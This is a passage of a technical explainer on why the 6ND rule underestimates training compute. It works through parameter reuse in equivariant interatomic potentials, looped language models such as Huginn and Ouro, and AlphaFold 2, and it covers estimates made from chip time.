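An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one. A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny distance, then computes the new forces and repeats. It may need millions of these steps, so each calculation has to be fast. Chemists usually calculate energies and forces with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, while a neural network's grows only in proportion to that number. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes potentials from Meta that take less than a second for calculations that can take hours with DFT.

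Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. In an equivariant network, rotating the input rotates the vector outputs in the same way, whatever its parameter values. Other networks have to learn this from examples. Equivariant networks typically use each parameter many times per atom, for several reasons whose effects multiply, and they also do some arithmetic that involves no parameters.

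### One use per neighbour

Most of these models treat the atoms as a graph, in which each atom has links, or edges, to its neighbours. In the experiments in which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured κ, an atom's neighbours were usually the other atoms within 6 ångströms, up to a maximum of 30. (Six ångströms is 0.6 nanometres, or about four times the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.)

The network keeps a list of numbers for each atom. At first, this list depends only on the atom's chemical element. In each layer, the network computes a message to each atom from each of its neighbours, based on the two atoms' lists and their relative position. It then averages or adds up the messages to each atom and uses the result to update that atom's list, a process called message passing. After one layer an atom's list contains information about its neighbours, after two layers about its neighbours'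 neighbours, and so on. At the end, the network turns the lists into an energy and a set of forces.

The same weights produce every message in a layer. An atom with 30 neighbours receives 30 messages, so the network uses each of these weights at least 30 times for that atom. A convolution similarly reuses its filter at every position in an image. Other weights, such as those that process an atom's list after the messages arrive, may be used only once per atom. If half of a network's parameters computed messages and the other half were used once per atom, r would be (30 + 1)/2 = 15.5 for 30 neighbours.

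This kind of reuse depends on the data as well as the architecture, and has nothing to do with symmetry. The molecules in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's training set have 27 atoms on average, and in a molecule of that size no atom can have more than 26 neighbours. Atoms in dense solids have more. Wood and colleagues timed their models on a repeating structure with about 50 neighbours per atom within 6 ångströms. A network with the same parameters would therefore do about twice as much computation on messages per atom for that structure as for a typical small molecule.

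Some networks also do separate calculations for pairs of neighbours, to account for the angle between two edges. Thirty neighbours make 435 pairs, so a weight used once per pair has a far higher reuse factor than one used once per neighbour. *Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs* (Passaro and Zitnick, 2023) gives a rough idea of the effect. DimeNet++, which uses angles, has 10.7 million parameters and took 1,600 GPU-days to train on a large set of catalyst structures. PaiNN, which doesn't compute over pairs of neighbours in this way, has almost twice as many parameters (20.1 million) but took only 67 GPU-days on the same dataset. This 24-fold gap isn't a ratio of FLOP, because GPU-days also depend on how well a program uses the chip and how long its developers train it.

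### One weight for several components

An ordinary network can multiply each number in a list by a different weight. An equivariant network can't always do this, because some of its numbers are components of a vector. Suppose a layer doubled the first component of a vector and tripled the second. It would turn (1, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0). Rotating the molecule by 90 degrees could change the input to (0, 1, 0), and the layer would then output (0, 3, 0). But rotating the original output gives (0, 2, 0), so the layer would break the symmetry. To preserve it, the layer must multiply all three components by the same weight, which means it uses one parameter for three multiplications.

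These networks use other kinds of features besides vectors. A feature of degree 0 is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, a feature of degree 1 is a vector with three components, and a feature of degree 2 has five components. A feature of degree l has 2l + 1 components, which mix with each other when the molecule rotates. Higher degrees describe directions in finer detail. Passaro and Zitnick found that raising the maximum degree from 2 to 6 cut their model's average force error from 26.7 to 21.3 millielectronvolts per ångström. Raising it to 8 brought no further improvement.

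A network usually holds many features of each degree, called channels. With C channels and degrees from 0 to L, each atom has C × (L + 1)² numbers, which is 6,272 for 128 channels and a maximum degree of 6. A layer that mixes the channels within each degree needs C² weights per degree, or C² × (L + 1) in total. It applies each weight to all the components of its degree, which makes C² × (L + 1)² uses per atom. That is an average of L + 1 uses per weight, or seven for a maximum degree of 6.

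The two effects multiply, so if the network ran this layer on every message instead of once per atom, r would be 7 × 30 = 210 for an atom with 30 neighbours.

### Products with fixed coefficients

A message also has to depend on the direction of the neighbour that sends it. Equivariant networks usually encode the direction with spherical harmonics, a standard set of functions that gives 2l + 1 numbers for each degree l. They then multiply these numbers by the neighbour's features. Multiplying component by component would break the symmetry, as unequal weights do, so they use a more complicated operation called a tensor product.

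The dot product and cross product from school physics are both tensor products of two vectors. The dot product is a single number that doesn't change when the vectors rotate together, and the cross product is a vector that rotates with them. A third tensor product of two vectors gives a five-component feature of degree 2. In general, combining a feature of degree a with a direction of degree b can produce features of every degree from |a − b| to a + b.

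To compute one component of the result, the network multiplies each pair of input components by a fixed number, called a Clebsch–Gordan coefficient, and adds up the products. Training never changes these coefficients, so they aren't parameters, but multiplying by them still takes operations. For example, combining a degree-2 feature with a degree-1 direction to get a degree-1 result involves a table of 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 coefficients. The network multiplies the whole result by one learned weight. In many designs, a small network computes this weight from the distance between the atoms.

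The number of ways to choose the three degrees grows roughly as L^3, and so does the number of coefficients in each table. Passaro and Zitnick therefore write that the compute for the full product grows as L^6, and that this is why most networks of this type stop at degree 1 or 2.

### Turning each edge to face the same way

Passaro and Zitnick found a way to compute the same product with much less computation. Their method, eSCN, is named after the Equivariant Spherical Channel Network they built with it. It first rotates the coordinates separately for each edge, so that the edge always points along the same axis. The network does this by multiplying the atoms' features by rotation matrices.

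Every edge now has the same direction, so only one of the 2l + 1 spherical harmonics of each degree l is nonzero, and the network no longer has to sum over the components of the direction. Most of the remaining Clebsch–Gordan coefficients are also zero. Each component of a feature of degree l has a label from −l to l, called its order. Passaro and Zitnick prove that an input component of order m can affect only the output components of order m and −m.

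This reduces the large product to a set of small ones. For order 0, the network multiplies one number by one weight. For each higher order, it multiplies a pair of numbers by a two-by-two matrix with only two different weights, one appearing twice on the diagonal and the other twice off the diagonal, once with a minus sign. The network therefore uses each of these two weights twice per edge. It then rotates the result back to the original coordinates.

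After the first rotation aligns an edge with a fixed axis, the molecule can still rotate around that axis. The pattern of repeated weights in the matrix preserves this remaining symmetry by making the output rotate with the molecule. The method's full title refers to this step from SO(3), the group of rotations in three dimensions, to SO(2), the group of rotations in a plane.

The network can learn the products of the fixed coefficients and the weights directly, so the coefficients drop out of the calculation. Passaro and Zitnick prove that the new weights correspond one to one with the old ones, so the network can represent the same functions with the same number of weights. The table counts the weights and multiplications for one channel on one edge, before any mixing between channels. The last column includes the rotations at the start and end.

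| Maximum degree | Learned weights | Coefficients in the full product | Multiplications with eSCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 1,225 | 99 |
| 4 | 85 | 27,225 | 475 |
| 6 | 231 | 207,025 | 1,323 |

At degree 6, the full product has about 900 fixed coefficients for every learned weight. Many of these are zero, so a program that skips them does less work than the third column implies. Passaro and Zitnick report that computation grows with degree L as L^3 for eSCN, instead of L^6 for the full product. These powers describe the trend at high degrees. Between degrees 2 and 6, they would imply a 729-fold increase for the full product and a 27-fold increase for eSCN, but the exact counts in the table rise 169-fold and 13-fold.

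The saving for a whole network is smaller, because the network also mixes its channels. Passaro and Zitnick find that the compute for this step grows with C² × L³ under both methods, so eSCN helps most when the degree is high and there are few channels. They trained two mathematically equivalent 64-channel networks, one using a standard tensor-product library and the other using eSCN. eSCN reduced compute by about a factor of ten at the higher degrees tested, which went up to 5.

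These two networks had the same architecture on paper and used the same data, but one needed far more computation, so training compute can depend on how a developer writes the program. For a language model, the differences between implementations are usually small, because nearly all the operations are multiplications of parameters that every program must do. For an equivariant network, an estimate should specify how the developer computed the tensor products.

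### One layer, counted

We can calculate r for one layer from the sizes Passaro and Zitnick give for their main model. It has 128 channels and a maximum degree of 6, and it ignores orders above 2 because including them made the model slower without improving its accuracy. They limited each atom to 20 neighbours, but this example uses 30, as in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments.

Order 0 has one component in each of the seven degrees from 0 to 6, which makes 896 numbers with 128 channels. One matrix reduces them to 256 and another expands them back to 896, for a total of 2 × 896 × 256 = 458,752 weights. Only six degrees have components of order 1, and five have components of order 2. For each of these orders, the network has two pairs of matrices, with 786,432 weights in total for order 1 and 655,360 for order 2. It applies each pair to both the positive and the negative components, so it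 uses each weight twice.

The layer has two sets of these matrices, one for each atom on an edge, which doubles the number of weights. After adding up the messages, it also runs a small three-matrix network for each atom. This network runs at 169 points on a sphere around the atom, so it uses each weight 169 times per atom. If its inner layers are 128 wide, it has 65,536 weights.

| Part of the layer | Parameters | Uses per edge | Uses per atom |
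|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, order 0 | 917,504 | 1 | 30 |
| Messages, order 1 | 1,572,864 | 2 | 60 |
| Messages, order 2 | 1,310,720 | 2 | 60 |
| Combining messages | 65,536 | 5.6 | 169 |

Multiplying the parameters in each row by their uses and adding up the rows gives 212 million parameter uses per atom. The layer has 3.87 million parameters, so each is used about 55 times per atom on average (r ≈ 55). If D counted edges instead of atoms, r would be about 1.8. Training the layer takes 6 × 55 × 3.87 million, or about 1.3 billion FLOP per atom, while 6ND would give 23 million.

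The count leaves out a small network that processes the distance between the atoms, and all the operations that use no parameters. With eSCN, the rotations add less than 3 percent. The layer also applies a nonlinear function to each message by converting the message to values on a grid of points and back, which adds about 7 percent. So nearly all the operations in this layer come from reusing parameters. With full tensor products, most would come from fixed coefficients. At degree 6 and 128 channels, the full table has 26 million entries per edge for each of the two atoms, compared with 6.7 million uses of the message weights.

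With 20 neighbours, r for the layer would be 37, and with 50 neighbours it would be 89. The hidden size of 256 makes almost no difference, because a larger hidden layer adds parameters and operations in nearly the same proportion. (Twelve layers of this size would have about 46 million parameters, but Passaro and Zitnick report 200 million for the whole model. A hidden size of 1,024 would bring the two figures much closer, so they may have trained the large version with a wider hidden layer than the one they describe.)

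### Forces from the slope of the energy

A potential can predict forces directly, as an extra output, or calculate them from the energy. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves, so in the second method the program works backwards through the network to find how the predicted energy would change if each atom moved slightly. Unlike directly predicted forces, forces calculated this way are guaranteed to be consistent with the energy, which helps keep the total energy constant during a simulation.

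Calculating forces from the energy roughly doubles the training compute. The forward pass takes two operations per use of a parameter. The pass back to the atoms' positions, which gives the forces, takes another two because it needs gradients for the inputs but not for the parameters. Training then compares the forces with the correct ones and adjusts the parameters, which requires going backwards through both earlier passes. That takes about twice as many operations as those two passes combined, or eight. The total is 12 operations per use instead of six.

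Developers can avoid much of this extra compute by using direct forces for most of the training. Wood and colleagues first trained their models to predict forces directly. In a second stage, they removed the part of the network that outputs forces and fine-tuned the rest to calculate forces from the energy. Their small and medium models went through both stages, but their largest model still predicts forces directly. If a share s of the atoms in D is used in the second stage, training takes about 6 × r × N × D × (1 + s) FLOP. With a tenth of the atoms in that stage, the total would be 10 percent higher than with direct forces alone.

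After training, each simulation step still takes about twice as many operations when the model derives the forces from the energy, because the program has to run a backward pass to the positions.

### Measured values

Research on how these potentials scale started later than it did for language models, and Qu and Krishnapriyan (2024) described it as still limited in *The Importance of Being Scalable*. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured κ for four architectures on the same task. They trained all four to predict forces directly, so the κ values don't include the extra pass. The table gives κ per atom and r, which is half of κ.

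| Network | How it represents direction | κ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 2.33 | 1.2 |
| EGNN | Vectors | 28.09 | 14 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 35.18 | 18 |
| eSEN | Features up to degree 4 | 74.36 | 37 |

6ND would therefore underestimate eSEN's training compute by a factor of 37. The largest eSEN model in the experiments has 3.7 million parameters, and the largest unconstrained model has 79 million. Over the full training set of 920 million atoms, the measured values imply 7.6 × 10^17 FLOP for eSEN and 5.1 × 10^17 for the unconstrained network. The eSEN model takes about 50 percent more compute with one twenty-first as many parameters. The 6ND rule would give 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP for eSEN and 4.4 × 10^17 for the unconstrained network, and so would wrongly rank the unconstrained network as the one that takes more compute.

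The value for eSEN is consistent with the worked example. The network uses the eSCN method with degrees up to 4 and orders up to 2, so it uses each message weight about 1.7 times per edge on average. An r of 37 then corresponds to about 22 neighbours per atom, which is plausible for molecules that average 27 atoms. The check is rough because the measured value also includes operations without parameters, and some of the weights do not compute messages.

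EGNN stores ordinary numbers and vectors for each atom. It computes its messages only from quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, such as vector lengths, so the message weights don't have to act on several components. With about 22 neighbours, r would be about 22 if every weight acted once per edge. The measured value is 14, which is lower, as we would expect if some weights act only once per atom.

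GemNet-OC differs from the other networks in that its features don't rotate, but its messages depend on the positions of up to four atoms at a time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had to give it more neighbours than the other networks, up to 50 within 10 ångströms, because it failed on some molecules with the smaller limit. An atom with 22 neighbours can be part of thousands of combinations of four atoms. Since r is only 18, the network must use most of its parameters far less often than once per combination.

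### Why the unconstrained network comes out near one

The value of r for the unconstrained network is harder to explain. This network also computes a message for every neighbour, from the two atoms' lists and their relative position, so one would expect r to be well above 1. A value near 1 would make sense if D counted edges, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh count atoms for all four networks.

They attribute the low value to the network's "mostly linear layers". That can't be the whole explanation, because a linear layer that runs once per neighbour still takes two operations per parameter for each neighbour. Based on the model sizes they list, a five-layer network of width w has about 12w² parameters. A matrix that turns two lists of w numbers into one has 2w² parameters, so five of them would account for 10w². If these matrices run once for each of 22 neighbours and the remaining parameters are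 used once per atom, r would be about 18.

A shortcut in the program could explain the difference. Multiplying two joined lists by one matrix gives the same result as multiplying each list by its half of the matrix and adding the results. The program can therefore multiply each atom's list by both halves once, store the results, and do only an addition and a small relative-position calculation for each edge. The number of matrix operations then doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. This works only for the first matrix in a message calculation, because a second matrix after a nonlinear function would have to be applied separately for each edge. The parameter counts leave room for little more than one large matrix per layer, which fits this explanation, but the paper does not describe the calculation in enough detail to confirm it.

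If this is the reason, this network's low value isn't typical of networks without built-in symmetry. An unconstrained network with two or three matrices in each message calculation could easily have an r of 10 or more. A lack of equivariance alone doesn't justify using κ = 2 for a potential.

The training method can also raise the number of operations per parameter. In another experiment, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by also running it on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and adding a penalty to the loss for errors in the rotated forces. This took six times as much compute for the same parameters and dataset. If D counts only the atoms in the original molecules, r rises from 1.2 to 7. Alternatively, D can include the rotated copies and r can stay at 1.2, but an estimate that makes neither adjustment would be too low by a factor of six.

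### What a billion parameters would cost

A high reuse factor makes large equivariant networks compute-intensive. With an r of 37, a network with a billion parameters would take as many operations per atom as a dense language model with 37 billion parameters takes per token. In the blog post *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, chaitjo judges that training equivariant networks with billions of parameters would be prohibitively expensive at present.

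Developers can increase the number of stored parameters without increasing the computation in proportion. Wood and colleagues' medium-sized model stores 1.4 billion parameters, but only about 50 million are active for any one structure. The model has several versions of each matrix, called linear experts, and combines all of them into a single matrix by weighted average, whereas the mixture-of-experts language models described earlier skip some of their experts. The weights in the average depend on the chemical elements, the total charge and similar properties of the whole structure. The network then uses the combined matrices for every atom and edge.

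Averaging the matrices uses all the stored parameters, but only once per structure. Wood and colleagues' datasets contain about 500 million structures and 30 billion atoms, or about 60 atoms per structure, so the averaging takes about 23 million multiplications per atom. If the active parameters had an r of 55, like the layer in the worked example, the rest of the forward pass would take about 2.8 billion multiplications per atom, and the averaging would add less than 1 percent to that.

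As with language models, N should count only the active parameters. Putting 1.4 billion parameters into 6ND would overstate the number of active parameters 28-fold and, with an r of 55, understate their reuse 55-fold. These errors would partly cancel by coincidence, leaving the result too low by a factor of two. The largest model in the same family has 700 million parameters, all active, so only the error from understating reuse would remain.

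## Models that run the same layers several times

A looped model reuses its weights by passing each token through the same stack of layers several times, whereas a message-passing network does so by applying them to many neighbours. *Universal Transformers* (2018) applied the looped design to the transformer and added a mechanism for stopping after fewer passes.

*ALBERT* (2019) described a compact version of Google's language model BERT that shares parameters across its layers. This sharing cuts parameters far more than compute. If 24 layers use one set of weights, the model stores a twenty-fourth as many layer parameters, but the forward pass takes just as many operations because every token still goes through 24 layers.

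Looped language models with billions of parameters appeared in 2025. They are attractive mainly because their small set of weights takes up little memory. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds that looping can improve a model with little extra storage, but each additional loop requires running the transformer again during training.

### From the number of loops to r

Many looped models also have a few layers before and after the loop, which run once per token. If T is the number of loops and s is the share of the parameters inside the loop, then

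r = 1 + s × (T − 1)

When the whole network is in the loop, s is 1 and r equals T, the number of loops. Otherwise r is smaller than T, sometimes much smaller.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained a family of models that shows the difference. Every model runs 20 layers per token, four of them outside the loop. The other 16 come from 16 separate layers, eight layers run twice, four run four times, or two run eight times. The table gives the number of parameters outside the embedding table for models of one width, with r calculated from the layer sizes.

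| Loops | Parameters (millions) | Share in the loop | r | Parameter uses per token (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3 | – | 1 | 98 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 67% | 1.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 40.2 | 51% | 2.5 | 102 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 35% | 3.5 | 105 |

The model with eight loops has less than a third of the parameters of the ordinary one but takes about 7 percent more operations per token, because it applies a small matrix before each loop. An r of 2.5 also explains an example from Schwethelm and colleagues, in which a looped model with 410 million parameters takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

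*Closing the Loop* (2026) makes the same point with whole models. It compares a looped model, which runs its 24 layers three times, with two ordinary models. One has 24 layers, matching the looped model's parameter count, and the other has 72, matching its compute per token. On a test of word prediction, the looped model did better than the 24-layer model and worse than the 72-layer one.

Each loop repeats attention's comparisons between tokens as well as the matrix multiplications, so for layers of the usual shape the attention term is still n/(12d) of the rest. Multiplying 6rND by 1 + n/(12d) therefore accounts for attention.

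### When the number of loops varies

The number of operations grows linearly with the number of loops, so the average number of loops can be used as T, as long as every token counts equally in the average.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, drew the number of loops at random during training so that their model, Huginn, would work at many depths. The average was about 32 loops, but most draws were lower and a few were much higher, so estimating training compute from a typical draw would give too low a figure.

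In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a small component called a router sets the number of loops for each token. If a third of the tokens went through the loop once, a third twice and a third three times, the average would be two, and an estimate based on the maximum of three would be up to 50 percent too high. But routers don't always split tokens evenly. The paper measures the spread as an entropy, which is 1.099 for an even split over three depths. Random routing reached that value, while one of the trained routers had an entropy of 0.297, which means nearly all its tokens went to the same depth. Without the measured average number of loops, an outsider can only calculate an upper limit on the compute.

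The loop count can also change during training. *UpLoop* (2026) starts with a shallow model, makes it deeper by copying layers, and adds the loops later. The shallow phase saves enough compute to offset the loops, so the whole run uses the same number of tokens and the same FLOP as an ordinary model. Applying the finished model's parameters and loop count to all the tokens would therefore overestimate the compute. Calculating 6rND for each phase and adding the results is safer.

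### When gradients run through only the last few loops

The factor of six assumes that every use of a parameter in the forward pass has a matching step in the backward pass. This is not true of many looped models. Running the backward pass through a loop requires storing that loop's intermediate results, which takes a great deal of memory when there are dozens of loops. Developers therefore often use truncated backpropagation, which carries the gradients back through only the last few loops, so the earlier loops have no backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong because it ignores how the weights affected the result in the earlier loops.

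Let B be the number of loops that the backward pass covers. Each parameter in the loop takes two operations in each of the T forward loops and four in each of the B backward loops, or 2T + 4B per token. The parameters outside the loop take six as usual. (The layers before the loop still receive gradients if the model feeds their output into every loop, as Huginn does.) Adding these up and taking out the six gives the formula in Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*:

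C = 6 × D × (N_once + (T + 2B)/3 × N_loop)

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop and N_loop is the number inside. If B equals T, the fraction is T and the formula reduces to 6rND. If the gradients cover only one loop, each further loop adds two operations per parameter instead of six. True compute is therefore between 2rND and 6rND, so an estimate that ignores truncation is at most three times too high.

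Xiong and colleagues trained models of five sizes, once with eight loops and gradients through two of them, and once with four loops and gradients through all four. The fraction is 4 in both cases, so both take the same compute. The models with four loops had lower losses at every size. For the middle size, with 239 million parameters and 17.2 billion training tokens, the formula gives 6.2 × 10^19 FLOP, while the paper reports 8.3 × 10^19. Attention and the final scoring of the vocabulary, which the formula leaves out, account for nearly all of the gap.

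### Huginn

Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters in the layers outside the loop, 1.5 billion in the layers inside it, and 0.5 billion in an embedding table, which the model also uses at the end to score the vocabulary. Geiping and colleagues trained it on 795 billion tokens. They ran the loop 32 times on average and backpropagated through only the last eight passes.

The forward pass uses parameters 2 + 32 × 1.5 = 50 billion times per token, so r is 50/3.5, or about 14. For training, the fraction (32 + 16)/3 is 16, and the bracket in the formula comes to 2 + 16 × 1.5 = 26 billion. Training Huginn therefore takes about as much compute as training an ordinary model with 26 billion parameters on the same tokens:

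6 × 26 billion × 795 billion = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The plain rule gives 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventh of the correct figure. Using 6rND without allowing for truncation gives 2.4 × 10^23, nearly twice the correct figure. Epoch AI's general formula also overestimates compute here, because it assumes the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. In Huginn it takes only about 0.56 times as many.

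Two published figures are close to the corrected one. Yao, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ARLoop* that training Huginn took 1.27 × 10^23 FLOP. They say they used the 6ND approximation, but their figure implies an N of about 26 billion, so they must have adjusted for both the loops and the truncation. Geiping and colleagues themselves write that the model used nearly as many FLOP as a 32-billion-parameter transformer would, which works out to 1.5 × 10^23.

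Recomputation may explain why their figure is higher. To save memory, their program discarded some intermediate results and calculated them again in the backward pass. Running the eight trained loops forward a second time would raise the equivalent size from 26 to 30 billion parameters. The chips do this extra work, but it isn't part of the mathematical training calculation, so an estimate should specify whether it includes recomputation.

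Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of the same network that went through the loop only once. Both versions had 3.5 billion parameters. After 180 billion training tokens, the single-pass version had used about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP and the looped version about 2.8 × 10^22. The looped version scored far better on school mathematics problems at that point, but it had used more than seven times as much compute.

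### Ouro with and without its loops

Ouro is a pair of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one has 1.4 billion parameters. The plain rule gives

6 × 1.4 billion × 7.7 trillion = 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is below 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose.

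Ouro runs its whole stack of 24 layers in a loop, so r is close to the number of loops, but that number changed during training. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops and trained on 3 trillion tokens that way. The loss sometimes jumped and the gradients were unstable, so they used four loops for the remaining 4.7 trillion tokens. Multiplying each phase's tokens by its loops gives 24 trillion plus 18.9 trillion, or 42.9 trillion passes of a token through the stack. The average is 5.6 loops per token, and

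6 × 1.4 billion × 42.9 trillion = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The plain rule puts the model below 10^23 FLOP, but the correct count is well above that. The exact loop count doesn't change this, since even two loops throughout would have given 1.3 × 10^23.

Some details of the model could change the estimate, though not enough to bring it back under the threshold. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop and trains on all of them, so the output table, which scores the vocabulary, is also used in every loop. The input table, with about 0.1 billion parameters, is only used to look up rows, so if the two tables are separate, the total falls by about 7 percent. Ouro can stop early on easy tokens when it generates text, but it runs every loop during training, so early stopping doesn't reduce training compute.

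Attention, by contrast, raises the estimate. Ouro's width is only 2,048, and its training texts grew from 4,000 tokens to as many as 64,000. If every text filled the available length, attention would add about 27 percent, for a total of roughly 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding attention to the plain rule without counting the loops would give about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate exceeds 10^23 only when the loops are counted.

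Yao and colleagues estimate 2.59 × 10^23 FLOP for the same model. This is exactly the compute for four loops on all 7.7 trillion tokens, so it leaves out the extra loops in the first phase and is about 28 percent too low. The finished model uses four loops, and a reader would find that number first.

The larger Ouro model needs one more correction because its parameter count also changed during training. After the first phase, Zhu and colleagues copied the 24 layers to make 48 and continued with four loops. Each token went through 192 layers both before the change (24 × 8) and after it (48 × 4). The first phase used the smaller network, so the total is 6 × (1.4 billion × 24 trillion + 2.6 billion × 18.9 trillion), or 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. The plain rule gives 1.2 × 10^23 for this model, which is too low by a factor of four but already above the threshold.

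The table compares the two estimates for these models and for Yao and colleagues' largest model, from November 2026. The last column accounts for Huginn's truncation and excludes attention.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loops | 6ND (FLOP) | Counting the loops (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 32 on average, 8 with gradients | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
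| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 7.7 trillion | 8, then 4 | 6.5 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 7.7 trillion | 8, then 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| ARLoop-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^22 |

Huginn's 32 loops are unusual. The developers of *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a compact model released in July, chose two passes as the best compromise in their experiments. Extra loops also require more compute and memory after training. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop is another full forward pass through the shared layers, which slows down every answer, and that standard software stores a separate set of attention keys and values for each loop. As long as developers keep to two, three or four loops, the plain rule's estimates for language models will usually be too low by a factor of about two to four, a much smaller error than for the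 equivariant networks.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, reuses its weights both across the input and in depth. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the main part of the network as 48 blocks that work on two arrays. One array has an entry for every residue in each of a set of related proteins, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues in the protein itself.

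A weight that acts on the pair array is used once per pair. For most of training, Jumper and colleagues cut proteins to stretches of 256 residues, which have 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, so the network used each such weight 256 times per residue. In the last stage they lengthened the stretches to 384 residues, which raised this to 384 times per residue.

The blocks also do a lot of arithmetic without parameters. Distances in a real structure have to be consistent with each other, so the network updates the entry for each pair of residues by combining the entries that link both to a third, for every possible third residue. The number of these triples grows with the cube of the sequence length, and a parameter count doesn't reflect this arithmetic or the comparisons in attention.

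The network reuses its layers through recycling, which feeds its output back in as input for up to four rounds in total. Training backpropagates through only the last round, so the formula for truncated loops applies. With four rounds every time, the factor would be (4 + 2)/3 = 2 instead of 4. In training, DeepMind drew the number of rounds at random from one to four, which makes the average 2.5 and the factor 1.5. Jumper and colleagues report that recycling improved accuracy markedly with little extra training time.

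AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, and the main stage of training used about 10 million samples, or 2.6 billion residues. The plain rule, with D counted in residues, gives 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP, about 2,000 times higher.

Reuse explains most of that gap. If every parameter acted on pairs, r would be 256, and with the recycling factor of 1.5 the estimate would rise to 5.5 × 10^20. The remaining factor of about five could come from the triangle products, recomputation, the last stage of training and error in the published figure. Epoch AI's number matches what the 128 processor cores that Jumper and colleagues used would have done in 11 days at about 40 percent of their top speed, so Epoch AI probably calculated it from the training time and an assumed speed. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because estimates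 from hardware usually depend on such an assumption.

An error of this size could distort comparisons between fields. Epoch AI finds in its data on biology models that the top language models trained on protein sequences used about ten times as much compute as the top specialised models, a group that includes AlphaFold. Applying the plain rule to both groups could make that difference look hundreds or thousands of times larger.

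## Estimating compute from chip time, and one model estimated three ways

To count a model's operations, one has to know its design, which developers often keep secret. A second method needs only facts about the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the highest FLOP/s it can reach, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieved. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image generator that OpenAI trained in 2020 using about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA V100s. A V100 can do 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have done 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

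The formula contains neither N nor r. A network that uses each weight thirty times takes longer to train, so the training time already includes the reuse. It also includes computation that can't be inferred from a parameter count. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11.

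The same method can check a FLOP count by calculating how long the training run would take. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, which have a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation, they would need a little over two months to do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues say such runs usually take two to four months, so the count is plausible.

### Utilisation and number format

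Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, and Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models. An outsider who assumed 35 percent for a language model would therefore rarely be wrong by more than a factor of two.

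A developer's utilisation figure isn't always independent evidence. Developers usually calculate it by multiplying the operations per token by the number of tokens processed per second and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they used 6ND for a network with a reuse factor of 30, their utilisation figure would be 30 times too low. Putting that figure into the chip-time formula would return the 6ND estimate, which is also 30 times too low.

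The peak speed depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed, and the gap can be much larger because chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices of short numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers but only 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA also advertises a 16-bit speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half the parameters. Epoch AI mentions MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers trained it on one V100 for a week but didn't report the format. The choice of format alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

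One can't assume which number format was used to train an interatomic potential. Wood and colleagues found that training only with 16-bit numbers increased their models' errors by 20 to 50 percent, depending on the task. They recovered the lost accuracy by doing most of the training in BF16, a 16-bit format, and then switching to 32 bits. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, write that such models must use 32-bit arithmetic, and they trained theirs that way.

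### Operations the model needs and operations the chips perform

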